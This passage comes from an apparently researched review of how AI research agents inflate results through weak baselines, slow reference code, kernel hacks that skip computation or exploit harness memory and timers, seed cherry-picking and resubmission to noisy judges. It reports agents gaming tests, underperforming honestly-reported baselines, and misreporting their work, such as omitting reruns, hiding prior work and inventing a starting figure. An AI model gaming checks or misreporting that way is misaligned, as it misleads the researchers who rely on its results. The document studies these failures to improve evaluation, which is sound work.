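| Too few datasets, models or seeds | 25.6% | 41.0% | 82.1% | Not directly, since it weakens the whole comparison |
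| Experiments differ from the plan | 17.9% | 20.5% | 33.3% | Partly, since it counts missing baselines and missing ablations together |

The table also shows that agents that rarely invent results can still run poor comparisons. Codex had by far the fewest mismatches, but often by running very small studies. None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference.

### Simple methods against automated discovery

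Human researchers who build discovery systems have left out simple baselines too. ShinkaEvolve and a similar, better-known system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, keep a population of programs, choose promising ones, and use language models to combine and improve them. To test whether this added complexity helps, Gideoni and colleagues used two baselines. The simpler one generates many programs separately with a language model and keeps the best. The other generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, regardless of score, and has it generate a new batch.

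They tried both baselines and ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems, with the same prompts, the same family of models and $20 per problem. They also tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings. The batch method beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. Plain repeated sampling beat it on two, tied on two and lost on five. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. Because of the cost, they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so a difference on any single problem could be luck.

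These results weaken the claim that the elaborate search produced the mathematical findings. They don't cast doubt on the findings themselves, because a computer can check that a circle packing is valid however someone found it. In one problem, an inequality in analysis, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem to allow a wider range of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. This human change improved the bound about twenty times as much as the original search had.

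A simple method also won when automated searches designed scaffolds, each a series of calls to a language model that together solve a competition mathematics problem. Asking the model the same question five or ten times and taking the most common answer beat every scaffold the searches found.

The re-test of FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, had a slightly different result. FunSearch used a language model to evolve rules for online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. The standard rule, BestFit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's rules used fewer bins than BestFit, and the 2023 paper in *Nature* presented these results as mathematical discoveries.

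Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, took one of these rules apart. FunSearch had evolved it for items with sizes from 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. The code is a list of eleven conditions, several of which have no effect. Write r for the space that would remain in a bin after the item goes in. The rule then amounts to this:

- if some bins would have r ≤ 7, choose among them, preferring the tightest fit;
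- otherwise, use the first bin with r > 21.

The rule works because no item is smaller than 20, so a bin with 15 units left can never take another item and that space is wasted. The rule either fills a bin almost completely or leaves enough room for another item. Herrmann and Pallez wrote a smoothed version of these two lines, which used exactly as many bins as FunSearch's rule in 68.8% of their tests and differed by fewer than two bins in the rest.

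FunSearch's rules beat BestFit by 2.0% on average with 500 items, but BestFit did better on average with fewer than 90. The comparison also favoured FunSearch, whose rules were evolved on items from the same distribution, while BestFit uses no information about which sizes to expect. A fairer baseline would be a simple rule that also exploits the known range of sizes. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on this range, so there was no specialised rule to compare against. They wrote one with two adjustable thresholds and report that it is simpler and more efficient than the evolved rules, and works for many more kinds of items.

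*Beyond the Hype* (2025), a broader test of bin-packing rules written by language models, supports part of this criticism. The rules clearly beat hand-designed ones on the kind of items used to evolve them, but most did poorly on other kinds. One exception, a FunSearch rule, came second overall on independent datasets.

### Agents against supplied baselines

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) removed most of these opportunities in *ResearchGym* by giving agents working baselines. They chose five papers that had received special recognition at 2025 conferences, kept each paper's data, scoring code and baselines, and deleted its new method. An agent running on GPT-5 then had 12 hours to beat the strongest baseline, with three runs on each task. It succeeded in 1 of 15 runs. The scores below use one main measure per task, and higher is better in every row.

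| Task | Agent's average | Agent's best run | Supplied baseline | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | 30.75 | 80.42 | 86.75 | 88.01 |
| Processing materials-science text | 13.95 | 41.85 | 84.40 | 85.35 |
| Matching images to text | 37.42 | 58.95 | 60.65 | 63.35 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
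| Reinforcement learning from generated experience | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

Even the one success, on time series, was partial. The agent beat the original paper's method on the measure in the table, but its best score on a second version of that measure was 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573.

How good these results look depends on what they are compared with. Claude Code, which Garikaparthi and colleagues tested separately, reached 98.5% of the original method's score on the first task, but the supplied baseline already reached about 98.8%.

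The low success rate mostly reflects the weak research ability of 2025 models and is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Many failures had causes unrelated to baselines, such as agents waiting for hours on crashed jobs, losing track of what they had tried, or running out of time. No agent in the study had to build its own baselines, so the study does not measure how many more "wins" there would have been if agents had built them.

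Garikaparthi and colleagues report that agents often skipped basic checks such as reproducing the baseline. In one reinforcement-learning run, the agent was supposed to train on artificial experience from a generator, but the generator never produced any. The agent described its pipeline as being in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17. The failure was obvious because the supplied baseline scored 3,395. If the agent had written its own baseline with similar faults, and that baseline had scored 10, the agent could have reported a 70% improvement.

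In another experiment, the agent tried to implement the original paper's method from a short description, without code or settings. Rebuilding a published baseline is a similar task, although a full paper would give the agent more detail. On the first task in the table, the agent's version was faithful to the idea but scored 78.52, while the original scored 88.01. An agent that used this version as its baseline could have presented its best method, which scored 80.42, as a gain of 1.9 points when it was 7.6 points behind the original.

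## Slow reference code and inflated speedups

When the task is to make code faster, the baseline is a running time, and a baseline shortfall is time that the reference code wastes. Most of the evidence comes from agents that write GPU kernels, the small programs that do a graphics chip's arithmetic. KernelBench has 250 tasks of this kind: 100 single operations, such as multiplying two matrices, 100 short chains of operations, and 50 complete neural networks. The agent's replacement for the PyTorch reference code earns

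speedup = reference time / new time

Suppose a new kernel takes 2 milliseconds and the reference takes 3, for a speedup of 1.5. If changing one setting would let the reference finish in 1.5 milliseconds, the correct speedup is 0.75, and the new kernel is slower than the reference. A reference that takes twice as long as it should doubles every speedup measured against it.

The new time can also be false. A kernel that returns without doing the arithmetic might take 0.02 milliseconds, and a timer that stops early can make a slow kernel look just as fast. Either one would appear to be 150 times faster than the 3-millisecond reference.

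A slow reference and a faked measurement need different fixes. A slow reference can be corrected by speeding it up and recalculating the speedups, without changing the submitted kernels. This does little about a faked measurement, because a fake 150x speedup would still appear as 75x against a reference twice as fast. Catching a fake requires testing what the kernel computes and what the timer covers.

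Benchmarks usually average speedups with the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n speedups, so a task at 2× and a task at 0.5× average 1×. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counts a task as 1× if every attempt is slower than the reference. Under that rule, the same two tasks average 1.41×. METR's best result, 2.01×, is therefore not comparable with averages that include slowdowns.

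### How a reference ends up slow

By default, PyTorch runs one operation at a time. For a chain of five operations, it may start five kernels, each of which writes its result to memory for the next to read. PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, can fuse them into fewer kernels and avoid many of those reads and writes. KernelBench times the uncompiled version, which METR calls "naive PyTorch" and considers much easier to beat than highly optimised code.

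*DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of training models to write kernels, timed submissions against both plain and compiled PyTorch. On the chains of operations, 28.6% of GPT-5's kernels were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as plain PyTorch, but only 3.6% met the same standard against compiled PyTorch. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the share fell from 26.7% to 3.0%. The stronger reference removed most of the large wins, but 22.1% of GPT-5's kernels and 20.5% of Claude's were still at least as fast as compiled PyTorch.

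Agents can beat compiled code, but they need to search more. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) used compiled PyTorch as the reference throughout *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*. With one attempt per problem, their fine-tuned GPT-5 averaged 0.81× the reference's speed. Their company's search agent, which generates and refines many candidates, averaged 2.12× and beat the compiler on 72.9% of problems.

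The number format can also slow the reference. Recent Nvidia chips contain Tensor Cores, units that multiply blocks of numbers at once. PyTorch's standard 32-bit matrix multiplication doesn't use them unless the user allows TF32, a format that keeps the range of 32-bit numbers but rounds off some of their digits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues explain in *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) that one line of code turns TF32 on, and that it makes some multiplications up to eight times as fast with negligible loss of accuracy when running neural networks. KernelBench left it off in the reference. An agent could turn it on, call the same Nvidia library that PyTorch calls, and report a large speedup without writing a better kernel.

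Very small inputs also distort the comparison, because starting a kernel takes a few microseconds whatever the size of its input. Suppose a reference starts four kernels at 5 microseconds each and spends 4 microseconds on arithmetic. A replacement that does the same arithmetic in one kernel takes 9 microseconds instead of 24, a speedup of 2.7. With inputs a thousand times larger, it takes 4,005 microseconds instead of 4,020, and the speedup almost disappears. A user with tiny inputs would benefit, but the 2.7 doesn't measure how well the kernel does its arithmetic.

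Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's creators, reports that dozens of the original tasks finished within microseconds, so the update enlarged their inputs. The reference time for one task, which applies ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero), rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Tehrani and colleagues similarly dropped training problems whose reference took less than a millisecond.

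Some reference code does work that algebra makes unnecessary. One KernelBench task shifts groups of numbers so that each group averages zero, then averages everything, so the answer is always zero. Zhang and colleagues identified three tasks with this flaw. GPT-5.5 found it in all three and returned zeros, for speedups of 34×, 71× and 235×. If the other 97 chains had stayed at 1×, these three would have raised the geometric mean to 1.14×.

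Zhang and colleagues removed the three tasks. They kept three others because the outputs still depended on the input, even though the best models used algebra to get speedups of more than 10× on them. Spotting such a simplification takes skill, but the size of the speedup depends on how wasteful the reference code is. METR had filtered more aggressively, removing 45 of the 250 tasks. Some of these had outputs that hardly changed with the input, so a kernel could pass by returning a stored answer.

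### What survived in KernelBench-Verified

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, write kernels for the benchmark. Each model got five tries per task without feedback, and its fastest correct kernel counted. The researchers then turned on TF32 in the reference and tested the same kernels on inputs that the models had not seen, so the changes in score came only from these corrections.

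GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, fell from an average of 1.43× to 0.88×. No model averaged 1× or more on any of the three task groups. On the chains, the faster reference alone lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85×. The hidden tests mattered more on single operations, where they lowered its average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and TF32 then lowered it to 0.90×.

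KernelBench's usual test inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. The hidden tests use these numbers unchanged, multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and multiplied by −1. A kernel that fails on any of the four versions counts as incorrect and is left out of the average.

Testing with negative inputs showed that the largest speedup in the benchmark, 374×, came from skipping the computation. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, and the original test inputs had no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote code that returned the input untouched if it had the exact dimensions used in the test. For any other size, the code ran a proper ReLU kernel, so a test that varied only the size would have missed the problem. The shortcut is hard to explain as a mistake, since GPT-5.5 also wrote the working kernel.

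A kernel can fail a hidden test without being a hack, though. Another GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, a well-known source of rounding error. It passed on the usual inputs and failed on the larger and smaller ones.

The table below counts the tasks on which the faster reference cut at least one model's speedup by half or more. It also counts the tasks on which the hidden tests rejected at least one kernel that had passed the usual test.

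| Tasks | Faster reference only | Hidden tests only | Both | Neither | GPT-5.5's corrected speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 | 0.90× |
| Chains of operations | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 | 0.85× |
| Neural networks | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 | 0.92× |
| All 250 | 53 | 29 | 6 | 162 | 0.88× |

After both corrections, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 then separately judged the code of each one. Both passed 405 of them, Claude alone flagged 8, GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, and both flagged 6. Zhang and colleagues read these six and accepted two, which had fixed the length of a loop to match the task's dimensions. That is standard practice because it lets the compiler produce faster code. They classified the other four, 0.9% of the 453, as hacks.

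That figure could be too high or too low. One of the four kernels computes a running product and stops once the product reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a shortcut that works only on the test inputs, but a product that reaches zero stays zero whatever finite numbers follow. The kernel is therefore correct for ordinary inputs, although its 4.3× speedup depends on reaching zero early. Another kernel applied each label to the wrong numbers, possibly because of an indexing mistake, and passed because the task averages about a billion random values. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues say that the eight kernels only Claude flagged used incorrect algebra, with results that happened to stay within the permitted error. These are also false wins, whatever the intent. Both judges had also written some of the kernels under review.

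When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and dimensions from the prompts for the four tasks, the models wrote new kernels without the hacks. Four tasks are too few to show how well this would work in general, and removing the dimensions also withholds information that legitimate kernels use to run faster.

The 0.88× average may understate what the models can do. The models wrote their kernels for a task whose reference used full 32-bit precision, but Zhang and colleagues timed those kernels against a reference that rounded more coarsely. This put any kernel that kept full precision at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would require telling the agent which precision it may use and running the reference at that precision.

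In a second experiment, which came closer to this, Zhang and colleagues asked for kernels in BF16, a 16-bit format that uses Tensor Cores by default, and also ran the reference in BF16. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63× on the chains and 1.12× on the neural networks, but still 0.90× on single operations. The models could therefore beat plain PyTorch in some settings even when the reference was not handicapped.

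The average speedup also depends on how strictly the harness checks answers. With a permitted error ten times smaller, GPT-5.5's average on single operations rose from 0.90× to 1.25×, although none of its kernels had become faster. The average includes only correct kernels, and the stricter test rejected additional ones, mostly slow. Reporting a speedup without the share of tasks solved can reward a model for failing hard tasks. The models also had no chance to test and revise their kernels, so the results are better evidence about KernelBench than about what an agent could achieve.

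### Kernels that skip the work

A well-known case of faked measurement is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the company Sakana AI presented in early 2025. The system used language models and an evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for its chips. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, the company announced speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. An outside user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check in some cases.

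Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* adds that one user measured a threefold slowdown, and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle error in the original code. Sakana issued a correction within days. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's acknowledgment that such a search can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox". Compiling the reference code would not have fixed this, but comparing results with the chip's maximum speed can expose the most extreme fake speedups.

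*KernelBench v0.1* describes one way such a memory exploit can work. The harness runs the reference and releases the memory that held its answer. The submitted kernel then requests memory of the same size, receives the same region with the correct answer still in it, and returns it without computing anything. METR removed one suspiciously fast result that it attributed to this effect. A harness can prevent the exploit by overwriting the old answer before the submitted kernel runs.

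Timing errors can also inflate speedups. A GPU can process several queues of work at once, and a timer that tracks only one queue may stop while the kernel is still running in another. METR excluded 17 solutions that used extra queues because it could not time them reliably, though not all 17 were necessarily hacks. The fix is to wait for every queue to finish before stopping the clock. Moving work outside the timed region causes the same problem in other speed contests, including those for training image classifiers.

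Tehrani and colleagues catalogued six hacks that require no flaw in the memory or the timer. The simplest is to call the baseline operator. Asked for a custom kernel for an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes sequences, the model calls PyTorch's existing LSTM and returns the result. The answer is correct and the speedup is about 1×, so it may be unclear why this would pay. The reason is the reward used in training. An incorrect kernel earns 0, and a correct one with speedup s earns

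reward = σ(1 + s − 1.8), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A submission that calls the baseline therefore gets a reward of about 0.55. A genuine kernel that runs at half the reference's speed gets 0.43, and one with a bug gets 0. Before this training, GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel for 43.7% of problems and beat the compiler on only 14.8%, so calling the baseline got a higher reward than most genuine attempts.

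A submission that calls the same operator as the reference, instead of writing a kernel, can't produce a large speedup against a sound reference. But if the reference has TF32 switched off, the submission can switch it on and look several times faster. The task then needs both a faster reference and a check that the agent wrote a kernel.

The other five hacks add a custom kernel for show. Tehrani and colleagues first check the code without running it. They find every custom kernel, trace names from the program's starting point, and give the submission 0 if the trace never reaches a kernel. Liu and colleagues instead run the program and record which kernels start. The last two columns of the table follow from how these two checks work.

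| Hack | What the submission does | Passes the code check? | Passes the run check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the existing PyTorch operator | No | No |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel but never calls it | No | No |
| Ghost optimization | Puts the custom kernel in a branch that never runs | Yes | No |
| Identity kernel | Calls the existing operator, then copies its result with a custom kernel | Yes | Yes |
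| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones | Yes | Yes |
| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and ignores its result | Yes | Yes |

A real but pointless kernel passes both checks, so Tehrani and colleagues have GPT-5 judge every submission that passes the code check. They give it a list of known hacks and a category for new ones.

### Hack rates during training and self-improvement

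Liu and colleagues show how models learn such hacks when training doesn't penalize them. An earlier project, AutoTriton, gave no reward to code that lacked the marker declaring a kernel in Triton, a simpler alternative to CUDA. Its model learned to include the marker but leave the kernel unused. Despite the check, about 10% of its submissions on single operations were hacks. Another submission skipped the real computation whenever the program was in training mode, which was the default.

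Liu and colleagues therefore ran each submission in both training and evaluation mode and marked it incorrect if no Triton kernel started in either. During training, the share of hacks on the chains fell from about 20% to about 3%. The final model's rate on single operations was 1.7%. Without the check, training stalled after about 50 steps. If these rates count only what the check detects, they leave out identity kernels and other hacks in which a kernel runs.

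Removing the hacks left a milder problem, which Liu and colleagues call lazy optimisation. In one example, the model wrote a working kernel for a simple sum and left everything else to PyTorch. Its kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time. Such a submission can run slightly faster than the reference and count as a win. Liu and colleagues added a reward for the share of running time spent in the model's own kernels, and filtered out most training examples with a low share. This substantially raised the proportion of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference. A compiled reference also helps, because trivial changes rarely beat it.

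In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, hack rates fell without any check aimed at hacking. In the paper's system, AIDE², one agent repeatedly rewrites another agent's code and keeps a new version if it scores better on hidden evaluations. The system accepted seven rewrites in eight days, and none of the tasks used to choose them involved kernels.

The researchers measured reward hacking with 38 pairs, each made up of a kernel task and a program that trains a small language or image model. The agents optimised each kernel's speed in isolation, and the researchers then put the kernels into the training programs. A pair counted as reward hacking if the isolated speedup was above 1.02× and the kernel either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there. The rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for one from the middle of the run and 32% for the final one.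 An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years also had a rate of 39%.

With 38 pairs, these rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases, so the final agent had only three fewer than the human-built one. The results come from a single line of agents, all running on Gemini 3 Flash, and the paper notes that the results don't identify which rewrites caused the fall. One possible cause is a reminder in the final agent's prompts that hidden data determines the score and that the agent should prefer robust solutions. A new rule for avoiding lucky high scores is an unlikely cause, because it never changed which solution the agent selected.

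The definition of a hack also covers unintentional failures, such as a kernel that works in the isolated test but crashes in a larger program, so the later agents may simply have written more reliable code. The test can miss a slow reference, too. If PyTorch runs with TF32 switched off both in isolation and in the training program, a kernel that switches it on can keep its speedup in both places and count as a genuine improvement.

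## Lucky runs and uneven measurement

A correct, well-tuned and fast baseline can still lose to a method that is no better if the method gets more tries or is tested under more favorable conditions.

### The best of several runs

Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the baseline. Both average 70% accuracy, and changing the seed moves a single result by a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The agent runs the baseline once, so its expected score is 70. It then runs its own method ten times and reports the best result. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected report is

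70 + 1.54 × 0.5 = 70.77

That is a gain of about 0.8 points from a method that adds nothing. With 20 runs, the best is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 0.9 points.

| Runs of the new method | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of beating a single baseline run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 95% |
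| 100 | 2.51 | 99% |

The last column doesn't depend on the noise following a bell curve. With ten runs of the method and one of the baseline, each of the eleven is equally likely to score highest, so the method wins ten times in eleven. The size of the win grows slowly after the first few runs and matters most when real improvements are small compared with the noise. If the agent has to report the average of five seeds each time, the noise shrinks by a factor of √5, and the best of ten such averages is only about 0.34 points too high.

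An agent also gets these extra draws from edits that make no real difference, because they usually still change the result slightly. Under autoresearch's keep-if-better rule, the second run has a one-in-two chance of setting a new record, the third has a one-in-three chance, and so on. After one baseline run and 100 useless edits, the agent would have kept about four "improvements", and its best score would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Karpathy's chart of 83 experiments had 15 kept improvements, and luck alone would also have produced about four. Most of the 15 were therefore probably real, although luck may have inflated the measured size of each.

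A score that won partly by luck tends to fall when someone repeats the test. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used automated searches to design extra rewards that help a reinforcement-learning program learn. An evolutionary search scored each candidate on three seeds per task, and its best candidate reached 0.707. On ten fresh seeds per task, its three finalists all scored lower, with the highest at 0.596. But the three finalists from a plain random search all scored higher on the fresh seeds, one rising from 0.510 to 0.619. Selecting lucky scores can't explain a rise, and the paper names the change of seeds as a competing explanation. A retest of the winner is therefore hard to interpret unless the baseline runs on the same fresh seeds.

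*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) calls it "seed cherry-picking" when an agent privately runs many seeds and shares only the best. Wen and colleagues list this among their own agents' reward hacks. They found that capping submissions suppressed such hacks only when the cap was around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Another remedy, in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), is to rerun the agent's best result on new seeds and report the average.

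### Near-identical reruns in InnovationEval

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, observed seed cherry-picking in an experiment with far more computing power. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) present early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as a recent human one. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its mistakes. The agents ran on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing baseline to beat.

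Only Sol improved on the baseline, apparently by copying older methods from memory. On a generous assessment, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although Fable claimed it did.

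Both agents had struggled to make progress and had turned to repeating almost identical training runs. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Readers can't allow for a score being the best of 20 unless they know that it is.

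Both agents also barely acknowledged earlier work they had drawn on in their reasoning, and they described their mechanisms in detail even though the mechanisms had little effect. Owen and Bye did not consider the write-ups directly untrue. The agents misled readers mainly by omission, so checking each statement in the reports would not have been enough.

The later models were no more open about their sources. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several poor results, and presented as its main novelty a change that contributed little to its score. Neither model matched the original paper. InnovationEval has so far used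 only one human paper as its target, so the 15% may not hold for AI research in general.

### Fulcrum's CIFAR-10 speedrun

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Programmers compete to train a neural network to 94% accuracy on it as fast as possible, using a single A100 GPU. In July 2026, Fulcrum, which is building a benchmark of AI research and development, gave this task to three models. Each model had five runs of up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) each.

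Claude Fable 5 started from Hiverge's record-holding program, which takes 1.98 seconds. By the end of the model's runs, the harness had measured an improvement of 22.0%. Fulcrum then audited the best run, removed the changes that affected only the measurement, and timed the remaining program 200 times. It took 1.828 seconds, a real improvement of 7.6%.

Fable set this new record by training first on images shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels, then on 28 × 28, and later on the full 32 × 32. The early steps take much less compute this way, though the network needs slightly more of them. The trick is common in speed contests on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, but had not appeared in public entries for CIFAR-10. Four of Fable's five runs used some form of it.

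The rest of the measured gain came from the conditions of the test. When the clock was running, Fable's program only replayed a recorded sequence of GPU commands. It had already prepared every batch of randomly altered training images, and had carried out a preparatory calculation known as whitening, in what it treated as untimed setup. The baseline did this work on the clock. Fulcrum's timings for the best solution show how much the conditions mattered:

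| Program and conditions | Time in seconds | Gain over the record |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge's program | 1.978 | – |
| Fable's program, setup included | 1.828 | 7.6% |
| Fable's program, setup left out | 1.766 | 10.7% |
| Fable's program, setup left out, faster machines only | 1.726 | 12.7% |

The last row reflects a search for faster hardware. The harness ran submissions on rented machines that differed slightly in speed, so each new submission was a chance to land on a fast one. It pooled all timings of identical code, which would normally stop an agent from gaining by resubmitting the same program. In one run, Fable got around this by submitting copies that differed in their bytes, which it called "risk-free lottery tickets on node speed". In another run, the same search took up about 60 rounds. The result is again the best of many draws, but the luck comes from the machine instead of the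 seed.

Fable also noticed that the first trial in each batch ran about 20 milliseconds faster than the next three, and suspected that the GPU was slowing down as it heated up. So it made the program wait 60 untimed seconds before each timed run, which saved about 9 milliseconds. In another run it switched to two GPUs, although the task was defined for one, and finished with a recorded time of 1.1435 seconds.

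The difference between 22.0% and 7.6% is only a rough measure of how much Fable gained by these tricks, because the final comparison used a different timer and many more trials. During the runs, the harness timed each submission only 4 to 16 times, and it measured the starting program at about 2.16 seconds instead of 1.98.

The other two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could not improve on Hiverge's program, so Fulcrum moved them to an older record, Keller Jordan's airbench, which takes 2.59 seconds. The harness measured gains of 22.9% for Opus and 23.4% for GPT-5.5, slightly more than Fable's 22.0%. Fulcrum had set the program to train for 10.5 passes through the data, more than it needed, and in every run the models cut this to between 9.0 and 9.75. Fulcrum credits this cut with the large majority of the gains. But the cut removes only 7–14% of the training, so unless the running time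 fell by a larger percentage than the number of passes, other changes to settings must have contributed a good deal too.

Fulcrum had added the padding because the program reached almost exactly 94% without it, so an unlucky set of trials could put it below the threshold. The agents then spent much of their time trying to fix the program. Agents evidently will debug a baseline when it is also their own starting point and a failing score would count against them. The padding avoided this distraction but gave the agents an easy improvement that any competent programmer would have found.

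An agent can also inflate a gain after the experiments by misreporting where it started. One Fable run never found the image-shrinking trick, and it only seemed to achieve a speedup because it happened to run on a fast machine. In its final report, Fable described an improvement from a "~12 s baseline" to 1.88 seconds, which would be an 84% reduction. But its starting program had scored about 2.17 seconds, and the 12-second figure appears nowhere else in the transcript. Fable also claimed credit for several design features that were already in the program it had received.

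### Arcadia Impact's three runs

Agents can benefit from noise in the grading just as they can from noise in the training. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, examined three projects in which teams of four to six Claude agents did alignment research, usually for about 16 hours. Agents submitted a couple of hundred findings per project, and each finding received a score on a shared leaderboard. The scoring data or judges were hidden, but the agents saw the scores, so the test was not truly held out.

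In the first project, the agents taught a model groups of invented associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could complete a group when given some of its members. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the work well, thought that all the agents had stayed focused. Arcadia then ran "check-ins", in which it copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would act differently without a competition. The check-ins and logs showed that one agent had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor. A second had dismissed the public score as uninformative and begun to optimise directly against the hidden one. A third had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row to benefit from noise, explaining that "the finalist takes my maximum". The researcher had missed these episodes, though they didn't spoil the project.

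In the most open-ended project, Arcadia asked the agents to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had "parasitised" the AI safety community. Language models judged the drafts, and the agents soon discovered that the scores were noisy, with the same content getting 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. All of the agents ended up repeatedly submitting the same text in the hope of a new high score, and the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions.

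The researchers tried several times to stop this. When they asked for new ideas, the agents made slightly larger changes to the wording, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting. When the researchers changed the scoring, the agents worked out that half the score now came from a simulated debate. They ran their own debates, found the results noisy too, and again went back to resubmitting. The researchers then gave them a better draft by a human colleague to start from. The agents submitted it and abandoned it when it scored poorly. Repeating the project with another Claude model, more time and no interventions led to much the same behavior.

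In the most successful project, the agents had to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) in a model. The backdoor had to survive further training without harming the model's general ability. The agents' early submissions already got the highest possible score, so the score stopped being useful almost at once. The agents then designed harder tests for themselves and used these to find a method that worked. When Arcadia repeated the project with one fewer agent, the new team noticed the same problem, built stronger tests and tried equivalent strategies.

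Arcadia thinks that agents that could no longer raise the score were free to pursue what the researchers wanted. This is plausible, but the three projects differed in much more than score saturation. The backdoor task had results that a computer could test, whereas the blog post had a fixed conclusion and an erratic judge. One episode in the blog project supports Arcadia's interpretation. An agent that had restarted with no memory of the contest stopped resubmitting and collected data from an online forum, but it returned to chasing the score when it lost first place on the leaderboard. A cleaner test would run the same task with and without a visible score.

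### Selection by test score

The selection of lucky results can be built into a research system and need not come from the agent's own strategy. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a project from idea to finished paper. Each has a component that compares completed experiments and picks the most promising one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues tested whether scores on a test that should have been held out influenced that choice.

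They took 20 projects and selected five experiments from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and changed nothing else. Each system chose 200 times from the original sets and 200 times from the altered ones. A system that ignored the test scores should have made about the same choices from both.

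| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems shifted towards high test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst-trained experiment almost half the time. The reversed scores are far more extreme than those in a normal project, so the table shows how sensitive the systems are to test results, not how much they usually inflate scores. A rough calculation gives an idea of the usual inflation. On a 500-question test, a method that is right 70% of the time has a sampling error of about two points. The best of five equally good methods would then score about 2.4 points too high if their errors were unrelated, and less if they tended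 to fail on the same questions.

Luo and colleagues also found results that agents had measured under easier conditions than the baseline. In one experiment, they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that no method should score much above 80% or 70% on the full set. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in 5 of 20 runs, three times with a score of 100%. It had used a small sample of the data or made up its own dataset, rather than training on the test data, and it sometimes left this out of the finished paper. The limit, which served as the best existing score in the comparison, applied to the full, noisy data. Agent Laboratory exceeded it once, by one point, after testing on only part of the data.

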